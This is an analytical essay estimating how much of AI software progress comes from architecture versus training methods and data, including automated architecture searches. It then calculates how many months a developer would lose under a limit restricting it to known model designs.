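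The claim needs checking before anyone bases an estimate on it. Kourabi and Patel give no source for it, and Ho and Berg considered GPT-4.1 a likely base for o3. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page says that for GPT-5 OpenAI concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model, which is compatible with the claim but doesn't identify the model. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI feeds data from its projects back into "mid-training", a phase between pretraining and post-training. Even a shared starting point therefore wouldn't show that reinforcement learning produced all the gains.

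### Whether the gains grow with scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the pass rate on unseen maths problems follows

R = R_0 + (A – R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R_0 is the pass rate at the start, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. At C_mid the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run correctly predicted the next 50,000.

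A better method can raise B, which makes its advantage grow with compute. With the ceiling held equal, Khatri and colleagues' preferred loss function had a B of 2.01, compared with 1.77 for an older one. If we set the two pass rates equal, as with the LSTM and the transformer, the gain is proportional to C^(2.01/1.77 – 1), or C^0.14. This gain grows about 1.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.4-fold for the transformer.

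A better method can also raise the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the network's last layer with more precise numbers, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The old method would not reach 0.55 with any amount of reinforcement learning, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level is infinite. But the effect depends on which other methods are used. In their final recipe, undoing almost any single choice, including this one, left the ceiling for the 8-billion-parameter model about the same.

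Model size may also affect how much reinforcement learning helps. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a correct one. In the remaining groups, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. At a success rate of 10%, 81% of groups include a correct attempt, so stronger starting models should learn faster. Forethought mentions this need for some initial success as one reason to expect reinforcement learning to work poorly below a certain scale.

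The experimental results mostly agree. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, although the two also differed in architecture and pretraining. Tan and colleagues compared models from one family, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate. Larger models improved more with the same compute, but the advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model even outperformed the 72-billion one at equal compute, because each of its training steps used less compute.

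Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained transformers on records of chess games and then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two phases. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during it. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose with the total compute budget, for example from 5% to 32% for the smallest of the four models compared. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same two patterns in maths.

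If this extends to architecture, a design that lowers pretraining loss also improves the model after post-training, and the two gains reinforce each other. Shen and colleagues didn't test this, because they used one transformer design for all the chess models and another for the maths model, and didn't compare designs. Their models were also tiny by current standards.

The experiments measure how pass rates rise with compute, but they don't give a formula for how the 10x changes with scale. Forethought points out that no one has produced a clean function from compute to compute-equivalent gain for this kind of training. Cheng and colleagues could reliably forecast maths scores up to about twice the compute they had fitted, but their forecasts for coding and planning, which were outside the subject of training, were much less reliable.

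### How thin the public data are

DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3. Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training used about 5% as much compute as pretraining for Alibaba's Qwen, and probably less than 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anson Ho says in his review for Epoch AI that there are too few figures to work out a reliable yearly trend. Anthropic once gave a figure of 3x a year for post-training, but called it an informal estimate and didn't explain it.

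Because reinforcement learning started with a share of 3.75%, a developer could use ten times as much of it and raise total training compute by only about a third. The resulting improvement would be partly due to scaling, but anyone who counts only pretraining compute would count all of it as software progress.

Trends in capability give indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its index of leading models rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Reasoning models appeared at roughly the time of this change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures, concentrated in programming and maths. It found none on the fourth, WeirdML, which allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused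 the acceleration, but other changes at the same time could have contributed.

### The effect on architecture's share

Some authors would leave post-training out of the sum. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, agrees that reinforcement learning is important but says its benefits are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". His objection is reasonable when a base model couldn't do the task at any affordable size. But on benchmarks that base and post-trained models can both partly solve, the gain can be converted to an efficiency multiplier, and leaving it out is equivalent to counting it as 1x.

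The table adds Ho and Berg's estimate to three earlier totals. The 3.2x column includes only the half they attribute to training, and the 10x column includes longer thinking as well.

| Architectural change and earlier total | Share before | With 3.2x added | With 10x added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, in Gundlach's total of 3,360x | 72% | 63% | 56% |
| Mixture of experts at 7x, in a total of 34x since the transformer | 55% | 41% | 33% |
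| Smaller changes since GPT-2, in Patel and Han's total of 15x | About 15% | About 11% | About 8% |

These figures are rough because the first two totals measure loss, the 10x measures benchmark scores, and the calculation assumes that the gains multiply. The middle row also leaves out better data, which Patel and Han found matters more than better recipes.

Reasoning also raises the value of architectures that take little compute to run. Cheng and colleagues generated 8,192 attempts at every training step, each up to 16,384 tokens long, so faster text generation saves compute during training as well as in use. Khatri and colleagues found that raising the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the performance ceiling, which makes it more important to handle long texts efficiently. The compressed attention and recurrent layers that add very little in pretraining could therefore bring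 a real training gain in this phase. Nobody seems to have measured this gain, so the table may understate architecture's share.

### Limiting architectures and limiting training methods

A list of permitted architectures from early 2024 would have allowed o1 if it included the architecture of o1's base model, but a list that also covered training methods might have forbidden it. In that case, the developer would have lost a gain of perhaps 10x on some benchmarks, in addition to any loss from the limit on architectures. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the date of the list.

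The wording of the list matters as much as the date. Reinforcement learning was already in use in early 2024, mainly with rewards based on people's preferences. An entry for "reinforcement learning" would have covered o1's training, but one for "reinforcement learning from human preferences" would not. Khatri and colleagues assembled their recipe from existing methods, so a broad list would permit it, while a detailed one might exclude changes as small as their loss function or even the more precise numbers in the last layer.

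New training problems are another borderline case. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, often at about $20,000 each, on which models practise using a browser. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from the software site GitHub to train its V3.2 model. A limit on architectures and training algorithms would not restrict this work, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, whose whitelist includes data generation, could.

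More compute can't always make up for a forbidden training method. A developer without a better architecture can usually reach the same loss by training longer or using a larger model. But if a developer's reinforcement learning method has a lower performance ceiling, running it longer adds almost nothing, and the developer has to start from a stronger base model instead. If that base model would need more text or money than anyone has, the extra compute required is no longer a useful measure of how far the restriction sets the developer back.

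## Judging whether automated researchers would change the share

All estimates of the share so far are based on research that people did. A limit to known designs would apply to research done by AI systems, which may speed up some kinds of research more than others.

Let s be architecture's current log share of software progress. If automation multiplies the yearly progress from architecture (counted in doublings) by a, and all other software progress by b, the share becomes

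new share = s·a / (s·a + (1 – s)·b)

A share of 20% rises to 38% if automation speeds up architecture research fivefold and everything else twofold. If those speedups are swapped, it falls to 9%. If both speed up equally, the share stays at 20%, however large the speedup. The share changes only if AI systems are better or worse at finding architectures than at finding other improvements, so general evidence that they are good at research doesn't help much in predicting it.

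### Searches for new architectures

The main reason to expect new architectures to account for a larger share of progress is that agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, usually by writing and running code) can try many designs cheaply. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ASI-Arch. One part proposes a change to DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that corrects its stored table as it reads, and writes the code. Another part trains and tests the result, and a third analyzes the results to guide the next round. The system can also look up about 150 notes the team distilled from earlier papers.

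ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art among designs of this type. They then trained the top five at 1.3 billion parameters. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the best scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet, while Mamba2, which human researchers designed, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet. On the six benchmarks that the search did not use, the five designs gained only 0.29 points on average.

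Differences of this size are hard to tell from noise. In the same test, Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it despite having lower perplexity. Perplexity is probably the better guide. The five designs lowered it on WikiText from 17.00 to between 16.65 and 15.77, a reduction that would otherwise take very roughly 1.2 to 1.7 times as much compute, by the Chinchilla formula. But all the models trained on the same number of tokens, and the new designs took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long per token as DeltaNet, so much of the gain would disappear at equal training time.

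Xu and colleagues also report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. The search had therefore not run out of variants, but this doesn't show that progress accumulates at the same rate, because every design had to meet the same standard. Ten designs that each gave a 1.2x gain would combine to give 6x only if they fixed different weaknesses. Most of them probably don't, since the best designs relied heavily on the same two kinds of component, gates and convolutions. A language model that classified the origin of each design idea labelled only 10% as original, and 7% among the best 105 designs. It attributed the rest to the literature or to the system's own earlier experiments.

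Liu, An and colleagues (2026) described a more tightly controlled search in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, which appeared in October 2026. They gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. Working as a team, the copies had 80 attempts to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a later member of the same family, and 63 of those attempts produced a trained model with about 150 million parameters. Every model had the same compute budget and optimizer settings, so the differences between them come from the architecture, apart from noise and how well the shared settings happened to suit each design.

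The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector to the layer's stored table. The vector contributes the same information to every query, and the layer updates the vector before correcting the table. At 1.3 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity on WikiText from 16.05 to 15.74, a gain of about 1.2x by the same rough conversion. The lead on synthetic retrieval tasks shrank from 4.0 points at the small size to 0.4 points at the larger one, while the score for common-sense reasoning went from slightly behind to 1.9 points ahead. The retrieval test that guided the search, which took less compute, had shown a gain of 21 points. Picking the best of 63 results on a low-compute test tends to overestimate the gain in this way.

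The different backgrounds seem to have helped. Without them, the team's best design scored about half as high on the combined measure, and the team stopped improving on it after 22 of the 80 attempts. Liu and colleagues think that agents that approach problems in the same way get stuck trying similar designs. They ran each version of the team only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that low originality may partly reflect how people organise the agents, which is easier to change than the underlying model.

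Both searches replaced one recurrent layer with another, which seems to count as new architecture only on the wide line. Neither provides evidence about the share, because the agents weren't allowed to improve the data or the optimizer. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) comes closer, because it uses one system to work on architecture, training data and training algorithms. But it treats them as separate tasks, so the agents never had to decide which was the best use of their compute.

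### Agents that may also tune the settings

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, the changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automatic search for good designs and settings that companies have used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker because they had no language model writing arbitrary code and learning from earlier experiments.

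Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* shows a log from an early run of the agent. Six of the first eleven improvements adjust ordinary settings such as the batch size, the warm-up period and learning rates. One changes the network's depth. The other four adjust how far back some layers look and how the position encoding works, so they count as architecture under the wide definition. None of the eleven introduces a new kind of component.

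*AutoScientists* (2026) reports a similar result from nine agents on the same task. They ran 75 experiments and kept seven improvements. Roughly half of the total gain came from halving the batch size, which let the model take about twice as many training steps on the same amount of text.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested the AutoML criticism directly. The researchers extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's code and compared standard tuning algorithms with agents that could rewrite the code freely. Each method had 24 hours on one chip. The score is the loss in bits per byte of text, so lower is better.

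| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting configuration | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | All of the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard tuning algorithm | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Another tuning algorithm, with suggestions from Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

The freedom to invent a new architecture brought no measurable advantage here. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and later models might make better use of that freedom.

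*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) seems to show the opposite. It compares two versions of an agent using GPT-5.4, one allowed to change everything and one restricted to settings such as learning rates and batch size. On English text, tuning those settings alone lowered the loss from 1.153 to 1.147 bits per byte, while the unrestricted agent lowered it to 1.123. Wijaya therefore attributes 81% of the unrestricted agent's improvement to architecture.

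Part of the disagreement is about what counts as architecture. Ferreira and colleagues' 14 settings include the number of layers, the network's width, the size of the attention heads and the pattern of long and short attention windows. Wijaya's restricted agent couldn't change any of these, so he counts gains from them as architectural. His instructions also encouraged the unrestricted agent to explore architectures, which would raise architecture's apparent share of the gains. Most of the useful changes the agent found were already familiar, including shared keys and values in attention and gated activation functions.

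The 81% also comes from models with 8.6 million parameters that trained for five minutes. Wijaya trained 20 designs in both short runs and two-hour runs, on descriptions of molecules instead of English, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.54. On the same data, the agent that could only tune did better than the unrestricted one, which used many of its experiments on structural changes that didn't help.

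Other automated gains have nothing to do with architecture. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, has sped up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic operations (METR, 2026). A faster kernel can do the same calculation in less time, with no gain per FLOP. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, suggests following the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model efficiently, because agents can be compared with human competitors there. The AI company Prime Intellect has run agents on this contest, and the ideas it tabulates from their runs are changes to the optimizer and its schedule.

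A fair test of the share would give agents one compute budget and let them change the architecture, the data and the training method. The experimenters would then put the old architecture back into the final system, retune it, and measure how much compute it needs to match the final system's performance. They should also run the reverse test, keeping the new architecture but restoring the old data and training method, because the gains may overlap. Wijaya's comparison is the closest so far to this test, but his agents couldn't change the data.

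### Ideas that need large experiments

In the published experiments, agents already propose a change, code it, train a model and interpret the result. People still choose the problem, the starting design, the measure of success and the budget, and the models are small. Karpathy's code had about 630 lines, and he acknowledges that a frontier company's training system is far more complex. He proposes that such companies let a swarm of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales".

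That last step takes a lot of compute. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, training the 63 small models in Liu and colleagues' search took about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP in total, and training the winner once at 1.3 billion parameters took nearly as much. More agents can supply more ideas to test, but they don't reduce the compute each test needs unless they also find better ways of experimenting.

Small tests can also reject designs that would be better at large scale. Suppose a new design needs half as much compute as the old one at 10^25 FLOP, and its efficiency relative to the old design grows 1.26-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, the rate for mixture of experts in Tian and colleagues' formula. At 10^19 FLOP its relative efficiency is then 2/1.26^6, or about 0.5x, so a search at that scale would reject it. Training each candidate at several sizes would reveal the trend, but runs at 10^18, 10^19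 and 10^20 FLOP together use about 11 times as much compute as a single run at 10^19.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including architectures, optimizers, data methods and ways of using hardware, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each one's original paper. Excluding the quarter of innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

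This trend is the best evidence in the catalogue that research is becoming harder to do with small experiments. But Barnett's main finding is that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or on eight H100 chips. The transformer, the most important architecture in the record, was developed with very small experiments. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly as much as three of the 63 models in Liu and colleagues' search. The compute for innovations has also grown more slowly than the compute for leading models, which has grown 4.2-fold a year by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate.

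Barnett's figures omit failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute the research took. But researchers with plenty of compute may use more than they need. He also couldn't include unpublished innovations from closed companies, which can afford the largest experiments. The share depends on how architecture compares with everything else, and he doesn't estimate separate trends for the two. His examples don't suggest an obvious difference. The AdamW optimizer took about half as much compute as the transformer, while RMSNorm took more than three times as much.

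### Why data research might speed up more

Agents may find better data more easily than better architectures. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, notes that many past improvements in pretraining data look like things automated researchers could test. They would train models on different versions of the data and keep the version that works best. A new filter or mixture of sources usually doesn't require changes to the training code, so an agent can run many comparisons without rewriting the network or its kernels. A new attention mechanism, by contrast, may need its own fast kernels before anyone can test it fairly.

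If Greenblatt is right, b could exceed a, and architecture's share would fall. But data tests have a scale problem too. Given Mohri and colleagues' results, an agent that tested only small models would choose filters too strict for large ones. If the good human text that filtering can extract runs out, architecture's share would rise again after an early burst of progress from data.

For research with a fixed amount of compute, the case for a smaller share looks somewhat stronger. Agents free to choose their own approach have mostly found better settings and familiar components, and the architecture searches have produced gains of well under 2x on small models. But nobody has measured a and b in the same experiment, so it would be reasonable to repeat the calculation with half and double the historical share. If that share is 20%, this range covers automation speeding up architecture research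 about two and a half times as much as other research, or the reverse.

### What happens when compute keeps growing

Forethought compares two models of where improvements come from. In the first, researchers draw from a fixed pool of improvements, each worth the same factor at any scale. More compute lets them run more experiments, but larger experiments don't make good ideas easier to recognise. In the second, many improvements only become valuable above a certain amount of compute, so each increase in compute opens a new, unexplored pool.

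The second model also explains why larger experiments make good ideas easier to notice. A new design has to beat a baseline that people have tuned for years. Suppose poor tuning cuts the new design's efficiency to a third. If its true gain is 2x at today's scale, its measured gain is only 0.67x, and its inventor gives up. If the true gain grows to 10x with more compute, even the badly tuned version shows a 3.3x gain, so less skilled researchers, human or automated, could find it.

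Delay can also make a discovery more disruptive. In Forethought's example, an algorithm worth 3x if found today might be worth 100x if found later, when training runs are much larger.

Forethought concludes that efforts to hold back algorithmic progress while compute grows will be less effective than people had assumed. It considers the historical record moderate evidence for this. Conversely, under a firm cap on compute, many improvements would never become valuable, so there would be less need to restrict research.

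Under the second model, progress could be either slower or faster while compute stays constant. Past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline rates suggest, which is a reason to expect slower progress. But the pools that open at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP may be unlike any that researchers have explored so far. If so, past rates are a weaker guide, and progress could be much faster.

The argument depends on future improvements behaving like a handful of past ones. The transformer and mixture of experts are changes of architecture, but the correction of Kaplan's rule is not, and Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale as well. New pools of improvements could therefore contain mostly training methods. The model gives a good reason to expect undiscovered improvements at larger scales, but a much weaker reason to expect a larger share of them to come from architecture.

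Automation might make discovery depend more on compute. Many agents could soon exhaust what small experiments can reveal. Further progress would then depend mainly on how quickly developers can afford larger experiments, and designs whose gains depend on scale would make up more of what remains to be found.

### A jump that past shares can't predict

Byrnes thinks that improvements to the transformer have brought little since 2018, but he still expects a sudden jump. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that researchers quickly get close to maximum efficiency. On the rival view he describes, efficiency rises by orders of magnitude through a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find. He also expects something other than language models to lead to human-level AI, and his view implies that this new approach would become efficient very quickly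 once somebody found it.

He thinks two differences from language models would make the jump even faster. The new kind of system wouldn't get its abilities from training data, so researchers wouldn't need years to improve the data. It would also need very little compute to go from random parameters to human-level ability, so researchers could test changes much faster. If he is right about compute, agents could find the new approach by working with small models, and the cost of large experiments wouldn't prevent it.

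The history of language models provides no evidence that an approach with these two properties exists. But the historical shares can't rule one out, because they mostly measure improvements within a single approach.

The record also can't show how often to expect such a change. On the narrow line, language modelling has had one new architecture between 2012 and 2026, the transformer. If such changes arrive at random at a constant rate, one event in 14 years is compatible (at 95% confidence) with anything from one every 550 years to one every two and a half years. The chance of another within three years could then be from 0.5% to 70%, before any allowance for automated research. Estimators should therefore treat a change of paradigm as a separate scenario instead of averaging it into the yearly share, and state openly that its probability is a judgement.

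## Turning the share into the cost of a limit to known designs

A developer that accepts a limit to known designs gives up a gain in training efficiency of some factor M. It can either fall behind or train with M times as much compute. How far it falls behind depends on g, the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

Suppose two developers start level and one of them accepts the limit. After t years, the unrestricted developer has effective compute E·g^t, where E is the starting amount. The limited one has E·g^t/M, which equals E·g^(t – d) with

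d = ln M / ln g

The limited developer is therefore d years behind.

### Worked delays

The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. (The 4.2 used earlier gives nearly the same results.) If software progress is 3x a year, g is 4.1 × 3, or about 12.3. If it is 10x a year, as Anson Ho suggested in his essay for Epoch AI, g is 41.

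| Gain forgone | Delay, software at 3x a year | Delay, software at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x (three years of newer model recipes) | 3 months | 2 months |
| 2x | 3 months | 2 months |
| 7x (mixture of experts) | 9 months | 6 months |
| 77x (the transformer's lead in 2017) | 21 months | 14 months |

The first row compounds the 1.24x annual gain from newer recipes in the grid of recipes and corpora. This is an upper bound on architecture's part of that gain, because the recipes also include optimizers and learning-rate schedules. But the grid contained only small dense models, so the bound does not cover gains from designs such as mixture of experts, or gains that appear only at larger scale.

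The delay isn't very sensitive to the rate of software progress. Giving up a 7x gain causes a delay of 11 months at the low end of Anson Ho's range (2x a year) and 4 months at the high end (50x a year). Uncertainty about M matters more. The published gains from mixture of experts run from 1.4x to 20x, depending on the comparison, which means a delay of 7 weeks to 14 months if software progress is 3x a year.

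The delay also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute stopped growing and software still improved 3x a year, giving up a 7x gain would delay progress by 21 months. Under the *AI 2040* plan, as Forethought describes it, the largest training runs would grow about 4.6x a year. With that growth and no software progress, the delay would be 15 months. Epoch AI notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If compute stayed flat and software improved 10x a year, the delay would be 10 months, close to the 9 months in the table.

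Estimators who have only a share can skip M. If architecture accounts for a share s of software progress, and software improves by a factor a each year, then each year under the limit adds a delay of

s · ln a / ln g

years. With a share of 20% and software at 3x a year, the developer loses about one month for every year the limit lasts. Halving or doubling the share, to allow for what automation might change, gives half a month or two months. At 10x a year the 20% share costs a month and a half. Faster software progress therefore shortens the delay from a fixed gain but lengthens the delay from a fixed share, because the same share then stands for a larger gain.

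Both formulas assume that the developer loses every new design. But the limit applies only to automated researchers, so people at the company could still invent architectures. The real loss would therefore be smaller, and how much smaller depends on how much of the research people still do.

### Paying in compute

To stay level, a developer can use M times as much compute, but it may struggle to get that much. At a growth rate of 4.1x a year, a developer's compute takes about 6 months to double, 17 months to grow sevenfold and 37 months to grow 77-fold. To offset a 7x loss today, the developer would need the compute it had planned to have in 17 months.

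xAI may have paid a price of about this size. Epoch AI estimates that its Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, took 6.6 × 10^25. Grok 4 nevertheless scored 147.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. If the figures are roughly right, though, a large developer can afford to use seven times as much compute as a close competitor. Using 77 times GPT-5's compute would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4.

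The extra compute also makes the model larger. If the developer scales parameters and data equally, a model with 77 times the training compute has about nine times as many parameters, and every answer costs about nine times as much to produce. A limited developer that waits avoids part of that cost. Over the 21-month delay, its compute grows about 11-fold and better software makes up the rest, so its model catches up with only about 3.4 times as many parameters.

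### Limits set in 2016, 2019 and 2024

Past dates give a feel for the size of the loss, because the designs that a limit would have excluded are now known.

A list drawn up in 2016 might have allowed LSTMs and no other kind of language model. In 2017 a developer limited to that list would have lost the transformer's 77x gain, equivalent to a delay of 21 months. By 2023 the gain had grown to about 1,300x, according to Gundlach and colleagues' fits, and the delay would have been 34 months. The developer would have needed about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train an LSTM that matched a typical notable model of 2023. That is nearly as much as the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, the leading model of that year.

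Other estimates of the transformer's gain imply a much shorter delay from the same ban. With the 9.6x that Ho and colleagues inferred from past models, the delay is 11 months. Whitfill's full correction cuts the gain to 1.3x and software progress to 1.13x a year, which shortens the delay to 2 months. The effect of the ban would also have depended on how the list was worded. An entry for "recurrent networks" would have permitted the xLSTM, which did at least as well as transformers in its developers' own tests. But a developer under the ban would have had to invent the xLSTM first, and its actual inventors borrowed the deep stacks and parallel training that came with the transformer.

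A list from 2019 that allowed only dense transformers would have ruled out mixture of experts. If mixture of experts gives a 7x gain, the developer would now be 9 months behind. These models train more slowly on real chips, which could reduce the gain to about 4x and the delay to 7 months. If the list had also frozen the activation function, the normalization and every other detail, the developer would have lost perhaps another 1.9x, which is half of the recipe gain since 2019 on a log scale. If the 7x and 1.9x losses multiply fully, they come to about 13x, or 12 months. The developer could still have used the better balance of parameters and data from the Chinchilla work, because it changes no part of the network.

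Developers already had mixture of experts by mid-2024. The main later change in architecture with a measured training gain is the mix of recurrent and attention layers in Moonshot's models, which gives about 1.16x. Forgoing it would set a developer back three weeks. But if the list had also covered training methods and excluded reasoning training, the developer would have lost a gain of about 10x on the benchmarks where reasoning helps, or 11 months of progress.

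| List | Gain forgone | Delay, software at 3x | Delay, software at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, LSTMs only, as of 2017 | 77x | 21 months | 14 months |
| 2016, LSTMs only, as of 2023 | 1,300x | 34 months | 23 months |
| 2019, dense transformers only | 7x | 9 months | 6 months |
| 2019, with all details frozen | 13x | 12 months | 8 months |
| Mid-2024, architectures only | 1.16x | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
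| Mid-2024, no reasoning training | 10x | 11 months | 7 months |

The 3x column is the better guide for the 2016 list, because that rate is based on models from 2012 to 2023. The 10x rate includes recent gains from post-training, so it fits the 2024 lists better.

Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough check on the last row. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, and o3, which does, came out within days of each other in April 2025. Epoch AI gives them index scores of 137.6 and 147.3. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, the difference equals about 8 months of progress, which falls between the two values in the table. The two models may share a base model, as Ho and Berg suspected, but nobody outside OpenAI knows.

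The delay from excluding reasoning training would have kept growing after the first reasoning models, because developers used far more reinforcement learning in the later ones. Kourabi and Patel attribute all of OpenAI's progress over 18 months to post-training. If that's true, a ban could have set OpenAI back by up to 18 months, minus whatever it would have gained by putting the same effort into pretraining.

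### Adding the chance of a jump

The loss from a past limit would have depended heavily on which years it covered, and the average hides this. Gundlach and colleagues' share of 72% for the transformer, with software at 3x a year, implies a loss of nearly 4 months for each year under a limit, or 11 months over three years. But on the narrow line, no three-year limit would have caused a loss close to 11 months. A limit from 2013 to 2015 would have caused no loss, because no new architecture in that sense appeared, while one that included 2017 would have caused a loss of 21 months. Gundlach and colleagues describe the same pattern in the history of progress, with rare changes of architecture separated by long periods of small refinements.

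Estimators can represent this by separating ordinary losses from a possible jump. Let p be the yearly chance that somebody finds an architecture as valuable as the transformer was in 2017. Over three years, the chance of at least one such discovery is 1 – (1 – p)^3. Delays add, because logarithms of gains add, so

expected delay = ordinary delay + chance of a jump × delay from a jump

The table below uses the 3 months from three years of recipe improvements as the ordinary loss. It leaves out the small chance of two jumps.

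| Yearly chance of a jump | Chance within three years | Expected delay, jump of 77x | Expected delay, jump of 1,300x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2% | 6% | 4 months | 5 months |
| 7% | 20% | 7 months | 10 months |
| 20% | 49% | 13 months | 20 months |

Software improves 3x a year in every row. The 7% row corresponds to one change of architecture in 14 years, which is the historical record when the line is drawn narrowly. The other rows are also well within the range consistent with a single event.

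In the 7% row, the developer has an 80% chance of losing 3 months and a 20% chance of losing 24. The expected loss of 7 months matches neither outcome, so a company deciding whether to accept the limit should look at both. It may be able to absorb a 3-month delay but not a 24-month one.

The risk looks even worse for a developer that plans to make up for the limit with extra compute. In the same row, the average of M across the two outcomes is about 30x, because the unlikely outcome requires 147 times as much compute. The expected delay of 7 months corresponds to a gain of only about 4.5x. A developer that budgeted for 4.5x would have far too little compute if the jump happened, and somewhat more than it needed if it didn't.

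A procedure for amending the list would reduce the risk. Suppose the rule let a developer adopt a new architecture after six months of safety work. After a 77x jump, the developer would still fall 21 months behind, but only until that work ended. The procedure wouldn't help if the limit applied everywhere and kept anyone from finding the design. No competitor would pull ahead then, but progress would slow for society as a whole, which may be what supporters of the limit want.

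p probably rises as compute grows. Forethought expects larger training runs to make undiscovered designs easier to notice, so a constant yearly chance may be too low for the later years of a long limit. Automated researchers not bound by the limit could also raise p, but nobody has the evidence to estimate by how much.

### Comparing the delay with competitors' leads

Whether a developer can tolerate a 3-month delay depends on how close its competitors are. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. For each day since January, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The formula's d is the same kind of look-back, so it can be compared directly with the four-month gap.

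The four-month gap depends on a lenient test, in which an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated resamples of the data. If its best-estimate score has to be higher, the gap is six months. Scores also differed by 8 points on average, which is about six months of progress at 15 points a year.

Leads among the closed models are shorter. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 was at the top of the index for about a year, and no later model has stayed there much longer than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Companies tend to lead for longer than individual models do, because a company can overtake its own model.

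Newer measurements give larger gaps for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about 7 months in September 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and 6–7 months in October in cyber capabilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different general index and found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

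The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true gap could be close to eight months. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that don't always run them at full quality.

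Turning the formula around gives the gain that a developer could forgo before its delay reached each gap:

M = g^d

| Gap | Length | Gain at 3x software | Gain at 10x software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median stay at the top of the index | 7 weeks | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| Open behind closed models | 4 months | 2.3x | 3.4x |
| Open behind closed models, stricter test | 6 months | 3.5x | 6.4x |
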